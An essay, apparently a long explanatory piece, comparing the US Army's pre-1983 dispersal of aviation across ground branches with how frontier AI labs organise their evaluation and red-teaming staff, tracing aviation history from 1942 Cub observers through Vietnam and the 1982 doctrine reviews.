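# US Army aviation before it had its own branch (1942 to 1983) and evaluation staff in AI labs

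## What proponency is, and how an army can be compared with an AI lab

The United States Army flew its own aircraft for about forty years before it created an aviation branch on April 12, 1983. From 1942 until then, its pilots, mechanics and flying manuals belonged to the artillery, the infantry, the armor, the transportation corps and other parts of the service, each with its own school and its own standards for a good career.

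Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have a younger specialty that shares some features with Army aviation. They employ people to test and attack their models, but they disagree on where in the company these people belong. OpenAI, for example, set up a central Preparedness team and reportedly divided it in 2026. The Army's forty years of experience suggest that labs may neglect these staff, that the staff's standards may be weak, and that labs may be late to put one office in charge of them. These claims still need to be tested, and the comparison may turn out to be poor.

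### Branches and proponents

The Army groups its soldiers by trade, and the main trades are called basic branches. Congress names twelve of them in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, including Infantry, Armor, Artillery, the Signal Corps and the Transportation Corps, and allows the Secretary of the Army, the service's civilian head, to add others. Aviation is still not among the twelve, but is a basic branch under that provision. The U.S. Army listed seventeen basic branches in *The Army Personnel Proponent System* (1997). Doctors, lawyers and chaplains belong to separate special branches.

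For a young officer, the branch is much like an employer. The U.S. Army's *Officer Professional Development* (2010), a career guide, defines a branch as the specialty in which officers enter the service, train and develop, and it allows a junior officer only one. Officers spend roughly their first eight years in jobs and courses that the branch has laid out. University of Arkansas Army ROTC's *Branches*, a page for students considering a commission, adds that officers rise through the junior ranks within their branch and wear its insignia for the rest of their careers. *Cultural Change in Military Organizations* (2025), a study of how the Army came to have a cyber branch, uses the analyst Carl Builder's term for the branches, "guilds", and quotes an officer on how painful it is to switch between them.

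The Army calls the office that writes the manuals on a subject the proponent, and calls that responsibility proponency. *The Army Proponent System* (1986) defined a proponent as the organisation with primary responsibility for a subject. For a branch, that is the head of the branch's school, who develops its doctrine (the official written guidance on how units fight and work), tactics, unit designs, equipment requirements and training programmes. Careers are a separate responsibility, held by a "personnel proponent". One officer can hold both roles, as the commander of the Army's Aviation Center did for aviation in 1997. A regulation from that year aimed to make a "single agent" responsible for each career field, from recruiting to discharge. Both regulations are later than the aviation branch, but the vocabulary is older. An article in the magazine *Army Aviation* describes General William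 Westmoreland, Army chief of staff from 1968 to 1972, giving "branch proponency" for assault helicopter units to the infantry.

A proponent has limited power over personnel. He recommends policy, but Army headquarters decides it. Central boards choose whom to promote, and under the U.S. Army's 1997 rules a proponent may communicate with those boards only through the published career guide. So even when one branch holds all the proponent responsibilities, the boards still decide its promotions, applying the branch's description of a good career.

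### A helicopter company with three owners

In an invented example from 1975, a company of attack helicopters (an Army unit of perhaps a hundred soldiers) has to learn to fly low behind the trees at night. Its manual has no chapter on this, and the manual belongs to the Armor School, which writes mostly for tank crews. The mechanics find that low flying fills the engines with dust and that they need a longer course, but their course belongs to the Transportation Corps, which is also responsible for trucks and boats. The commander, a Field Artillery captain, works out the technique himself over two years without losing anyone. He then comes up for promotion against artillery captains who spent those two years with guns.

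Even if all three branches do their own work well, nobody below the Army's top leadership is responsible for whether the company can fly at night. This is dispersed proponency, in which several bodies share responsibility for a subject and none is responsible for all of it. Field Artillery is the captain's carrier branch, meaning the ground branch a pilot belonged to and competed in for promotion before 1983.

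The invented example is close to the historical record. Armor owned attack aviation and Transportation owned aircraft maintenance, according to an account in *Army Aviation*. In the U.S. Army's *Aviation personnel meet modern warfighting demands* (2008), a sergeant major who had served before 1983 recalled that helicopter crew chiefs shared a branch with "the truckers", and the historian Jim Williams described pilots who could not take the jobs they needed to be competitive in their own branches. Morris (2023), an anniversary article in *Army Aviation*, quotes the Aviation Center's historian, Billy Croslow, as explaining that flying was like an additional qualification. He said officers learned to fly, served in a flying unit and then returned to their branches, so the Army kept little of what they had learned.

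There was also a case for the arrangement. Infantry used the assault helicopters and armor used the air cavalry, so each branch had reason to want a say in how those aircraft flew. Senior officers feared that a separate aviation branch would cut pilots off from the soldiers on the ground. Rudolph Ostovich, who later commanded the Aviation Center, told Morris that he had also doubted the idea of a separate branch.

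### Evaluators, red-teamers and capability teams

An evaluation is a structured test that measures what an AI model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might set a model forty break-in exercises on a closed computer network, count how many it completes, then give it better tools and repeat the test to see the most it can complete. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail, so that the company finds faults before somebody else exploits them. A red-teamer might spend a week coaxing a model into giving instructions that its makers trained it to withhold. The result is a list of faults rather than a measurement, though many people do both kinds of work.

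Practitioners define red-teaming differently. For *Organization Matters* (2025), researchers interviewed people who red-team generative AI. Two who worked for outside contractors described it as a simulated attack that looks for technical risks, while employees of technology companies described more interpretive work, concerned with how a system responds and with the people who use it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) defines it more broadly than either group. It argues that red-teaming should bring several disciplines together and examine the development process and the company's incentives as well as the product, which would mean a red team auditing its own employer.

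A capability team works to make models more able. Its members also run tests, and an engineer could move between capability work and evaluation without much retraining, but the results have different consequences. A low score gives a capability team something to fix in the next round of training, while an evaluator's finding that a model can do something dangerous, or that a safeguard fails, may be a reason to hold back a product that colleagues have spent months on. Good evaluation often ends with nothing happening, which is awkward to put in a performance review, much as two years of careful night flying did little for the artillery captain's career.

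### The four powers of an owner

"Ownership" is too loose a term for comparing an army with a company, so it helps to split ownership into four powers. An owning function is an office that holds all four powers for a specialty.

| Power | Who holds it for an Army branch | What to ask about a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standards | The branch school, which writes doctrine | Who decides how a test must run and which result is good enough? |
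| Training the people | The branch school, which designs the courses | Who teaches new evaluators, and does anyone check that they can do the work? |
| Managing their careers | The personnel proponent, who lays out the path; central boards then promote | Who hires, rates and promotes evaluators, and what senior post can they reach? |
| Advising the leadership with authority | The branch chief | Who takes a bad result to the people who decide on a release, and must they answer it? |

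The last power is the hardest to observe from outside. In the Army, identifiable people exercise it. The aviation branch's senior sergeant told Morris that he, a two-star general and a chief warrant officer go out daily to "fight for all aviation Soldiers" when the Army makes decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) offers one measure for companies. It grades the documents in which AI developers set out how they will handle severe risks. Half of the mark for oversight depends on having a board committee that oversees decisions about risk, and half on having some other governing body with that job. One company scored zero because its document mentioned neither. The grade covers only the document, so a company could have such a committee and leave it out, or mention one that never meets.

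### Three claims and their tests

No published work appears to compare Army aviation before 1983 with the evaluation staff of AI labs, so there is no earlier literature to correct the comparison made here. *Cultural Change in Military Organizations* is the closest work. It compares aviation with cyber operations, a newer military specialty, but does not discuss AI companies.

Neglect should show in money, posts, promotion and the time allowed for the work. In a lab, money includes computing time as well as salaries. Congress included a useful checklist for a small specialty in a 2017 law, which provided that bomb disposal would become a basic branch unless the Army certified that the specialty had a separate budget line, at least one general qualified in the subject, a bomb disposal officer in the office that manages its careers, courses at successive career stages, and posts at headquarters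 and in the major commands. The Army sent in its report in September 2020, and the new branch was never created. Evidently a specialty can remain within another branch if certain conditions are met. Equivalent provisions for a lab's evaluators would be evidence against neglect. Signs of neglect would include a budget limited to whatever a capability team can spare, a lack of senior people who have done the job, or tests that begin a few days before a fixed launch date.

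Short deadlines alone prove little, because everyone in a lab works in a hurry. The deadlines of evaluation staff should be compared with those of capability teams in the same company. Outside testers seem to get very little time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes the turnaround that companies demand of them as "razor-thin", but evaluation staff may be in a different position.

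Departures are another sign. In 1983 the Army was losing about 40 percent of its aviation warrant officers, the technical specialists who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers and do much of its flying. Training one pilot cost roughly $254,661. Of the 859 people it trained that year, the Army expected 344 to leave when their obligations ended in 1987, a loss of $88 million, according to the U.S. Army's 2008 article. A survey from the period traced the departures to poor professional development, pay, and a lack of leadership roles. Departures are limited evidence, though, because people also leave, or stay away, for reasons that no owner can fix. Applications to become a warrant officer fell from 3.2 to 1.8 per vacancy between 2000 and 2005, when the aviation branch was about twenty years old.

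Evidence of weak standards would be two teams in one company measuring the same risk by different methods, results that nobody else can reproduce, or faults discovered after release that an ordinary test would have caught. Evidence against weak standards would be written procedures that every team must follow, and outside testers who repeat the work and get the same answer. Standards could also be weak because the science is young and nobody yet knows how to write better ones, so that explanation has to be ruled out. If organisation is the problem, labs with a central team should have visibly better standards than labs without one.

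Measuring delayed consolidation requires two dates, when an organisation knew it had a problem and when it gave someone responsibility for the whole problem. The length of the delay depends heavily on the choice of the first date. Aviation waited 41 years counting from 1942, or 36 counting from 1947, when the Air Force became a separate service. The cyber branch was created in 2014, about a decade after the military first defined cyberspace as a domain of war and four years after it set up a joint cyber command. For a lab, the natural unit may be the model release instead of the year. A lab that had a central team early counts against the claim that consolidation is delayed, and one that had a central team and then broke it up does not fit the Army's sequence.

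The word "delay" also implies that a single owner is the right outcome. *Cultural Change in Military Organizations* gives some reason to doubt that. The Army built a cyber branch, the Air Force mostly renamed its communications specialists, and the Navy created no distinct cyber career until Congress intervened, so the technology did not determine how each service organized its cyber staff. According to the study, the Army's new cyber culture also fits poorly with the rest of the service.

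The Army has had the same dispute over drones. War Room (2026), a publication of the Army War College, reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill in June 2024 that would have made a Drone Corps a basic branch, while General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, wanted to keep drones in existing formations. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense argues for a separate branch on the grounds that it is hard to win promotion in an old branch while arguing for something that would make that branch obsolete. The author is an advocate, but the point also applies to an evaluator whose manager wants to ship the model.

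### Differences known in advance

The Army had 455,397 soldiers on active duty in August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). No lab's testing staff comes near the size of a large Army branch. Schools, written career paths and promotion boards are partly ways of managing people who will never meet, and a team whose members all know one another may not need them. The labs are also young. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so neither has existed for as long as the roughly forty years Army aviation went without its own branch.

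The Army also has a single leadership, so the Secretary could create a branch for every Army pilot at once. Nobody has that authority over OpenAI, Google and Meta together. The labs can organise their evaluators in opposite ways in the same year, so a finding about one lab may not hold for another. The labs also compete with each other, and a month that one spends on testing may give another a month's lead. The Army's branches competed for money and posts, but not to release a product first.

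Finally, evaluators can quit more easily than Army pilots could. A pilot who finished training in 1983 owed the Army about four years of service, while an evaluator can take the same skills to a rival within weeks. This ought to shorten any neglect, because the company soon has to compete to keep the people it is losing. It could also hide the neglect, since the staff with the most to complain about may already have left.

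## How Army flying spread across the branches, 1942 to 1973

The arrangement that lasted until 1983 began with planes in a single branch, the field artillery. On June 6, 1942, the Secretary of War ordered light aircraft for that branch. *Organic Army Aviation in World War II* (Kitchens, 1992) begins its history with that order. The planes were to be "organic", the Army's word for people and equipment that belong permanently to a unit rather than on loan from a higher headquarters.

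### One branch at Fort Sill

Artillery crews often fire at targets they cannot see, so somebody has to watch where the shells land and radio back corrections. Before 1942, the Army Air Forces, the semi-independent part of the Army that later became the Air Force, handled observation from the air. They favoured large, fast aircraft, which flew too fast for their crews to observe the ground properly or correct artillery fire, according to the U.S. Army's *Early Combat Use of Army Aviation Aircraft*.

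During the Louisiana manoeuvres of September 1941, some artillery units used Piper Cubs, small commercial planes flown by civilian pilots. Major General Robert Danford, the Chief of Field Artillery, reported that only these units were uniformly satisfied with their air observation. He asked for Cubs in every division, with artillery officers as the pilots. *Army Ground Forces and the Air-Ground Battle Team Including Organic Light Aviation* (Greenfield, 1948) gives the Army's official account of what followed. The War Department's operations staff advised against the idea, on the principle that an army should not scatter its resources. The Chief of Staff's office still ordered a trial, and in the spring of 1942 the boards that observed it reported strongly in favour. Lieutenant General Lesley McNair, who commanded the Army Ground Forces, thought their report "proved little", but he soon became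 one of the programme's main defenders.

Each artillery battalion received two Cubs, two pilots and a mechanic, which gave an infantry division ten planes. The Field Artillery School at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, set up a Department of Air Training and graduated its first 18 pilots on September 18. The planes flew in combat in North Africa that November. By August 1944 the pilots had their own manual, the War Department's *Organic Field Artillery Air Observation* (1944).

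The artillery still didn't control much of its own aviation, though. The Army Air Forces bought the planes, did the heavier repairs, taught basic flying and decided who qualified as a pilot. They also had to send Fort Sill a hundred qualified pilots a month, but the first batch were all men who had failed to become Air Forces cadets. The Air Forces' own rating board passed only 41 of these 104 men. Fort Sill tested eleven of those who had passed and found that five could fly well enough. The school's commandant called the conditions "chaotic" and asked for the Ground Forces to take over recruitment, rating and training. He got a compromise, under which the Ground Forces sent 25 officers a week to the Air Forces for basic flying lessons.

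Even so, the programme worked. Greenfield attributes this to having planes on the spot when a unit needed them, and pilots who understood what the unit was trying to do. The Air Forces also gave each field army a squadron of 32 somewhat larger planes, which operated from the nearest Air Forces airfield, sometimes far from the fighting. Their pilots were enlisted men trained only in flying. Ground commanders found these squadrons a poor substitute for planes of their own. Two observers whom the Air Forces sent to Europe and the Mediterranean in early 1945 agreed, and recommended that pilots train in the branch they would serve. Their testimony carries some weight because it went against their own organisation's claim to the work.

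Having one owner did not help Army flying much when someone else controlled the equipment. In March 1944 a conference that included an Air Forces representative agreed on a night-flying course at Fort Sill, and the Ground Forces asked for running lights on the training Cubs. In May the War Department's operations staff vetoed the request, ruling that pilots could train at night only in planes with night-flying instruments. Fort Sill never taught the course during the war. The Ground Forces were also cautious about asking for better planes, because the operations staff had warned that if artillery flying grew beyond its stated missions, the Air Forces would be free to renew their demand to take it over.

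### The other branches get planes

By then much of the Army was borrowing the artillery's Cubs. Tank units, infantry and engineers used them to scout, carry messages and supplies, evacuate wounded men and direct columns of vehicles. McNair had proposed in November 1942 that other ground units get planes too, but the War Department did not agree. In January 1945 the Ground Forces asked for just 98 more aircraft, for cavalry reconnaissance squadrons, and the War Department refused again.

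General Jacob Devers, who took command of the Ground Forces in July 1945, settled the question of additional planes for ground units in a conversation with Ira Eaker, the Air Forces' deputy commander, on July 25. The War Department approved the terms on August 9, five days before the war ended. Each infantry division was to get six additional planes, each armored division nine and each cavalry division seven, with one or two for various smaller tank, cavalry and engineer units.

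The agreement applied the reasoning used for the artillery to other branches, but it changed who was responsible for flying. When only the artillery flew, it used the planes, trained the pilots and wrote their manual. Now several branches used the planes, and each could keep its pilots close to its own troops. This was the start of dispersed proponency in Army aviation. *Branchhood* (Albertson, 2023) reprints a later defence of this system by Brigadier General William Maddox, who recalled that officers from the cavalry, infantry and other branches began flight training immediately after the war.

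### What the Air Force would allow

Congress confirmed the Army's right to fly in the National Security Act of 1947, which also made the Air Force a separate service. The act provided that the Army would include "such aviation" as "may be organic therein" (quoted in Stockfisch, 1994, *The 1962 Howze Board and Army Combat Developments*). That definition was vague, and the two services argued about it for years.

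Under the Key West agreement of April 1948, the Air Force was to give the Army close combat support, airlift and reconnaissance. According to Tate's *Army Aviation as a Branch, Eighteen Years After the Decision* (2001), Army leaders saw a loophole that let the Army provide this support itself where the Air Force failed to. Tate also reports that Army helicopters could weigh no more than 4,000 pounds and could do only observation, liaison, photography and some resupply. He attributes these limits to the 1947 act, but they are better understood as part of the later bargaining between the services. The Army and Air Force secretaries reached further agreements in October 1951 and November 1952. Stockfisch thought that limits on an Army aircraft's weight and how far past the front it could go made "no particular sense".

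The Air Force also acted as the Army's purchasing agent, and it resisted when the Army wanted many more helicopters. Army historian Edgar Raines reports in *Army Combat Branches* that a dispute over buying cargo helicopters kept the first of two transport companies out of Korea until December 1952, about seven months before the armistice. According to Tate, the Army had begun to buy its own by 1953.

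The performance of the helicopters that did reach Korea was a strong argument for more. The Army deployed about 600 and evacuated more than 23,000 casualties in them. Tate notes that this success drew attention away from the helicopter's possible use as a weapon.

### A school without a branch

The Army renamed its flying programme "Army aviation" in 1949. In January 1953 the Department of Air Training at Fort Sill became the Army Aviation School. The school moved to Camp Rucker (later Fort Rucker), Alabama, in 1954 because Fort Sill was too small for both artillery and aviation. An aircraft test board and an office for developing new tactics joined it there. Stockfisch observes that aviation now had the organisation of a combat branch and a technical service, except that its officers still belonged to older branches. He thought this exception was "wise". It protected the Army from accusations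 of building a second air force, and it let aviators promote new ideas from inside the established branches.

The Army Aviation Museum's *Part III- Coming of Age* traces the debate over a separate aviation branch back to the time of the Korean War, which ended in 1953. Opposition came partly from the Army's experience with the Army Air Corps and then the Air Force. Many in the Army believed that both had been unreliable in supporting ground troops, even after receiving the resources to do it, and feared that a new body of full-time flyers might be the same.

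Spreading aviation across the branches left room for experiments. In June 1956 the Aviation School's commander, Brigadier General Carl Hutton, began a programme to arm helicopters and put Colonel Jay Vanderpool, who was not a pilot, in charge of the experiments. Vanderpool's team of three officers and two enlisted men worked in off-duty hours and at weekends. They mounted two machine guns and a set of rocket rails on a small Bell helicopter, with gun sights borrowed from the Navy. Nobody knew whether the airframe could take the recoil, so they fired first from a low wooden platform, then with the rotor idling, then in a hover, and then at increasing speeds. The helicopter was undamaged. Vanderpool later wrote a manual for "air cavalry" modelled on a 1936 horse-cavalry manual, in language that senior officers knew well. The Infantry Center at Fort Benning was also running its own experiments.

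All this was cheap and inventive but not very rigorous. Stockfisch argues that in the mid-1950s the Army could have begun a long programme of instrumented field trials to test its claims about tactics and the effects of weapons. It did not, and this mattered a few years later, when it had to judge a far larger proposal in a hurry. It is hard to know whether an aviation branch would have started the trials sooner.

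### Two boards and a much larger plan

In January 1960 a board under Lieutenant General Gordon Rogers met to plan the Army's aircraft for the decade. It recommended buying two helicopters that became standard in the Army, the Bell UH-1 "Huey" and the larger CH-47 Chinook. It also proposed studying airmobile units, which would give up many of their trucks and use aircraft to move and fight.

The push for a bigger programme came from outside the Army. The Office of the Secretary of Defense had asked the services to justify their equipment needs with analysis. In its paper on aviation, the Army staff praised the benefits but asked for surprisingly few aircraft. Robert Williams, a leading Army aviation advocate, later agreed that the paper was "pretty sad". On April 19, 1962, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara ordered a new review and named the advocates he thought should take part. Aviation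 evidently had able supporters, but the Army had not made their case through official channels.

The resulting Howze Board, led by Lieutenant General Hamilton Howze, had 293 official members. It had about 125 helicopters and 25 aeroplanes, and flew more than 11,000 hours in under six weeks, mostly at low altitude. One person died and eleven were injured. In one exercise, an infantry company with enough helicopters for a single platoon crossed four miles of wooded mountains and attacked within an hour. The same move on foot would have taken 24 hours. Howze described the work as "tactical experimentation", meaning trials to see what was practical.

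The board reported in less than four months and recommended turning five of the Army's sixteen active divisions into air assault divisions. Each would have 459 aircraft, compared with about 100 in an ordinary division, and about 1,000 ground vehicles instead of 3,452. It could lift a third of its infantry at once. The board also recommended air cavalry combat brigades, each with 316 aircraft, including 144 attack helicopters. The whole programme would increase the number of Army aviators from 11,500 to 20,800 and aircraft from 4,878 to 8,317, at an extra cost of about $4.2 billion over five years.

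The Air Force set up its own board to refute these proposals. The Army got permission to form a test division in February 1963, and in the summer of 1965 that division went to Vietnam as the 1st Cavalry Division (Airmobile). The war made a final decision based on the tests unnecessary. Stockfisch thought such a decision would have been difficult and controversial because most of the tests had been so improvised.

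### Vietnam and Westmoreland's division of aviation

The Army owned about 1,600 aircraft at the end of the Second World War. During the Vietnam War it sent more than 5,000 Hueys to Southeast Asia, according to the Army Aviation Museum, and Tate puts the peak number of helicopters in Vietnam at 2,600. *Logistical Support of Airmobile Operations* (Harber, 1971) quotes General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam before he became chief of staff, as saying that Army aviation "has made our conduct of this war possible".

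Westmoreland nevertheless kept aviation divided. As chief of staff he assigned responsibility for the different kinds of aviation unit to different branches. Maddox, by then the Army's director of aviation, set out the division in 1971:

| Kind of unit | Its work | Branch responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Assault helicopter companies | Carrying troops into battle | Infantry |
| Air cavalry and attack helicopter companies | Scouting, and attacking from the air | Armor |
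| Aerial artillery | Firing rockets in support of ground troops | Artillery |
| Heavy-lift companies | Moving heavy loads | Transportation Corps |
| Mohawk companies | Gathering intelligence from a twin-engined aeroplane | Military Intelligence |

The Infantry Center was the proponent for the lift companies and dealt with how they should fight and with the tables that set their personnel and equipment. Other branches had pilots too. Medical Service Corps pilots flew the ambulance helicopters, Signal Corps pilots served in signal units, and Ordnance pilots ran projects to develop aerial weapons.

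Maddox defended the system by comparing aircraft with tanks and guns. The Army could have concentrated all its tanks under a few senior headquarters, he wrote, but it normally gave tank and artillery battalions to division commanders, who could bring them together when needed. Higher commanders kept some extra battalions to influence a battle. He argued that aircraft should be assigned the same way, so that front-line units had them full time instead of depending on occasional visits from the Air Force. In his view, the Army had already been "down the centralization path", and that approach had not met its needs.

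Albertson points out that artillery and armor, unlike aviation, were branches, which weakens the comparison. A tank battalion could spend the whole year under a division commander while the Armor School trained its officers and wrote its manuals. Maddox gave good reasons for putting aircraft under ground commanders, but those reasons do not settle who should write a pilot's manuals or manage his career. To defend dispersed proponency, he also needed evidence that pilots did better work because they belonged to the branches they supported.

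In Vietnam, units with their own attack helicopters, such as the 1st Cavalry Division, answered calls for fire in an average of twelve minutes, and more than half of the response times averaged ten minutes or less. Some accounts describe crews aiming rockets within 65 metres of their own troops, and within 35 in an emergency. Infantrymen liked this support so much that artillery commanders had to keep reminding them to use artillery when it would do. Tate, who gives these figures, doubts that the Air Force could have matched them. He reports that infantry and armor leaders partly credited the pilots' backgrounds, because many aviation officers had come from the other combat arms and understood what was happening on the ground.

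The leaders who held this view had seen the results themselves, and it agrees with what ground commanders had said about the Cub pilots. Still, the effect of a pilot's branch is hard to separate from the effect of having helicopters in the same division as the infantry, working with the same procedures every day. Colonel Samuel Kalagan, an aviator who wrote in favour of a branch in 1975, raised another problem. Before the war, regulations had called for aviators to spend one year in five with their ground branch, but during the war the Army stopped giving them this duty unless they arranged it themselves. Warrant officers attended none of the ground branches' career courses and served no qualifying tours with them, yet by Kalagan's account they gave the troops in Vietnam the same support as commissioned pilots did.

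## Doctrine and careers without an aviation branch, 1973 to 1982

Much of what Army pilots learned in Vietnam was a poor guide to the war the Army began preparing for in 1973. The enemy in Vietnam had little air defence, while Soviet forces in Europe had radars, guns and missiles that made it dangerous for helicopters to fly in view of them. The Arab-Israeli War of October 1973 showed American officers how deadly such weapons had become. The Army had just founded its Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) to oversee the branch schools. According to Tate, TRADOC concluded that helicopters would have to fly "nap of the earth", as low as possible behind hills and trees, and that the Army would have to fight skilfully at night.

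Several ground branches shared the job of turning these conclusions into manuals and courses for pilots, under the system that Maddox had defended in 1971.

### Five schools and two manuals

In February 1981 TRADOC ordered a review of all of Army aviation. Staff at the Aviation Center at Fort Rucker did the work and reported in January 1982. Their Mission Area Analysis listed 77 problems and proposed a remedy for each. Some were small changes in procedure, and others would have reorganised much of the Army.

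The staff found that responsibility for tactics, doctrine, organisation and unit training had hardly changed since Maddox described it. The Armor Center at Fort Knox, Kentucky, was responsible for attack, scout and light observation helicopters. The Infantry Center at Fort Benning, Georgia, had utility helicopters, such as the Huey. The Transportation Center at Fort Eustis, Virginia, had medium and heavy cargo helicopters, and the Intelligence Center at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, had surveillance aircraft. The Aviation Center had only utility aeroplanes.

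It also produced only two doctrinal manuals, one on protecting aircraft from enemy weapons and the other on managing airspace and air traffic in a combat zone. Neither explained how to fight, because the other schools were responsible for the manuals on fighting.

This was awkward because different kinds of helicopter work together. In an air assault, Hueys carry the infantry, attack helicopters escort them and Chinooks bring in guns and ammunition. An officer planning one would have needed guidance from Fort Benning, Fort Knox and Fort Eustis. The staff at Fort Rucker reported that the schools' separate work had often produced "contradiction and confusion" and manuals that did not follow a common standard.

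Lieutenant Colonel Carl Putnam had defended the system in 1975, in an article that Albertson reprints in part. He argued that aircraft were a way of doing jobs that the branches already had and taught. If the infantry needed helicopters for an infantry job, it should supply the people who knew how to use them. He thought an aviation branch might help aviators but would add nothing for the Army.

His argument depends on the branch schools teaching their officers to use aircraft, but by 1982 they were not doing so. The Mission Area Analysis reported that the armor, infantry and other schools had no programme of instruction on aviation. The first helicopter course at Fort Rucker taught pilots to fly but covered little about tactics. A young armor officer could therefore train at both Fort Rucker and the armor school without taking a course in how to fight with the helicopters he was about to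 lead.

The Aviation Center stood to gain from these findings because it wanted the work that the other schools were doing, and TRADOC had asked for a long list of problems. *Mission Area Analyses Conducted by the Army Training and Doctrine Command* (1983), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, explains that TRADOC was responsible for finding deficiencies in twelve mission areas and proposing solutions. Without the totals for the other areas, the 77 problems do not show that aviation was in worse shape than the rest of the Army.

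The TRADOC Review, a separate study later in 1982, is better evidence because its staff also asked people outside aviation. They visited units and schools, held interviews and gave questionnaires to 603 aviators and ground soldiers. The prevailing opinion was that aviation's doctrine and training were deficient and the schools had too few staff who knew the subject. Tate does not report how many people held each view.

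Respondents also thought that ground commanders knew too little about what aircraft could do. This seriously weakens the case for dispersed proponency, whose defenders wanted to keep aviation close to the ground branches so that pilots and ground troops would understand each other. After a decade of that arrangement, the pilots' future commanders apparently still did not know how to use them.

The ground schools did some useful work on aviation. The Armor School developed the idea of putting a division's helicopters into their own brigade under a colonel. The 1976 edition of the Army's main operations manual also described what attack helicopters should do in attack and defence, and put them under the brigade or battalion commander in contact with the enemy. Pilots had a general account of their role but lacked consistent instructions for carrying it out.

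### General Starry's letter

General Donn Starry, who took command of TRADOC in July 1977, tried to settle the Aviation Center's position in a letter of August 21, 1978. He made the center's commander TRADOC's "primary advisor" on aviation but left specific tactics, doctrine, organisation and unit training with the "mission proponent", the school responsible for each type of aircraft.

If the commander at Fort Rucker noticed that the Armor School's instructions for scout helicopters conflicted with the Infantry School's instructions for the Hueys behind them, he could tell Starry and ask the two schools to agree, but he could not rewrite either manual. By Tate's count, he had to coordinate with seven branch schools this way. That is more than the Mission Area Analysis named, presumably because branches such as the Signal Corps and the Medical Service Corps also had pilots.

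Tate thinks the letter made matters more complicated. Its wording seems clear enough, but under it the one school that dealt with all of aviation had no authority over most of it. Starry could have overruled any of the schools, but he also had every other subject in the Army's school system to attend to, so a commander in his position would normally leave such questions to a proponent.

Starry knew the arrangement well because he had commanded the Armor Center, the proponent for attack helicopters, from 1973 to early 1976. In 1981 TRADOC, still under Starry, ordered the review in which the Aviation Center's staff criticized its results, although a tank officer might reasonably have thought that the people who planned armored battles should also decide how attack helicopters fought in them.

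### Two careers at once

Dispersal also made it hard for officers to build an aviation career. A commissioned pilot competed for promotion against the other officers of his carrier branch, so he needed the posts that his branch valued. General Robert Shoemaker, in *A Decade of Transition, 1973-1982*, recalls that the branches specified in detail what lieutenants and captains had to do to become "branch qualified". Their timetables left no room for flight training. At Fort Sill, where Army flying had begun, young officers understood that they could no longer be both qualified artillerymen and pilots.

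Tate repeats a story from Benjamin Harrison, a retired general, about a field artillery captain of the period. His assignments officer asked where he wanted to take his advanced course, the training that prepares captains for larger responsibilities. The captain chose Fort Sill because he needed the artillery training. The officer told him not to waste his time, because he would never get a good artillery post, as a captain or later, and might as well go somewhere he would enjoy.

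Harrison presents this as typical but gives no name or date. He favoured an aviation branch, and Shoemaker was one of its most outspoken opponents, so it is significant that both describe the same problem. But they argue from rules and experience, not from a comparison of promotion rates.

Flight pay gave officers a reason to keep flying. It began in 1913 as compensation for danger, and for decades a pilot with a desk job could keep it by flying four hours a month. After the Korean War, the Air Force had more pilots in desk jobs and its new jets burned more fuel, so this "proficiency flying" became expensive. In *The Aviation Career Incentive Act of 1974*, a thesis on how the Air Force applied that law, McAlear (1978) explains that Congress had been looking for a cheaper arrangement since the 1950s.

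After Congress passed the *Aviation Career Incentive Act of 1974*, a qualified officer could draw flight pay of up to $245 every month, including the months when he had a ground job. In return, he had to spend at least six of his first 12 years of aviation service in flying posts, and 11 of his first 18. Officers called these checkpoints "gates". Flight training counted towards them, but proficiency flying did not. An officer who missed a gate lost the continuous payments, although he could still be paid for later periods of flying.

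Tate writes that Congress set strict limits on how long pilots could spend away from aviation. The act itself did not forbid ground jobs, but officers who spent too long in them could lose flight pay. An officer who flew for exactly six of his first 12 years had to fly for five of the next six to pass the second gate in full. In roughly those years, his rivals in the infantry or artillery would be holding the staff posts that led to battalion command. Officers who fell a little short, with nine or ten years of flying, kept the pay until they had 22 years of service as officers.

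McAlear found that most Air Force officers were passing their gates by 1977, partly because the Air Force counted flying time generously. The act had not noticeably improved the Air Force's retention of young pilots. Unlike Army pilots, Air Force pilots did not also have to qualify in a ground branch such as the infantry. Shoemaker complained that Congress and the Defense Department treated all military pilots alike, and that the gates rewarded flying but hardly rewarded teaching the rest of the Army to use its helicopters.

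### From too many pilots to too few

The Army trained 1,255 new aviators in 1973, down from more than 7,800 in 1969. It was also dismissing officers, and Shoemaker recalls that the cuts among captains in 1973 fell heavily on pilots. Colonel Kalagan reported in a 1975 article that the Army dismissed 22 percent of the aviators in the branches that had them in 1974, compared with 18 percent of the other eligible officers. He also pointed out how little ground duty wartime pilots had done.

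Kalagan suspected that selection boards were holding the pilots' lack of ground duty against them. Putnam replied that the Army had fewer aircraft after Vietnam and so needed fewer pilots, as with any other skill. He added that some pilots had kept their jobs by moving to branches that were short of officers, such as Finance and Signal, and that the ground branches were absorbing surplus pilots into their own posts. A separate aviation branch, with only flying posts to fill, might have had to dismiss more. Both explanations fit a gap of four percentage points, and the old system's ability to absorb surplus pilots was a real advantage.

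By the late 1970s the Army had gone from a surplus of aviators to a severe shortage within about five years, and pilots suffered from both. The Army responded to the shortage by delaying aviators' branch schooling, cutting back their ground assignments and putting majors into captains' flying posts. These measures filled cockpits but took away the jobs that the officers needed for promotion in their carrier branches.

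In 1979 the Army announced a new career pattern for aviators. Lieutenants had previously needed two years of service before starting flight training. Now 85 percent of the officers in each flight class would be second lieutenants straight from their branch's basic course. This weakened the main argument for carrier branches, that pilots brought experience of ground fighting to the cockpit, because many of the new pilots would have attended an infantry or armor school but never served in an infantry or armor unit.

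A pilot who stayed with aviation had few chances to command. A division or corps generally had only one aviation battalion, and so one command for an aviation lieutenant colonel. The whole Army had about seven aviation commands for colonels. In 1975 Kalagan had counted 9,500 commissioned and 5,000 warrant officer aviators, and wrote that together they made up the Army's second-largest branch. Creating an aviation branch would not by itself have produced more commands, and opponents used the shortage as an argument against creating one. If pilots lost access to infantry and armor posts, they might have had even fewer chances to command.

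### A specialty instead of a branch

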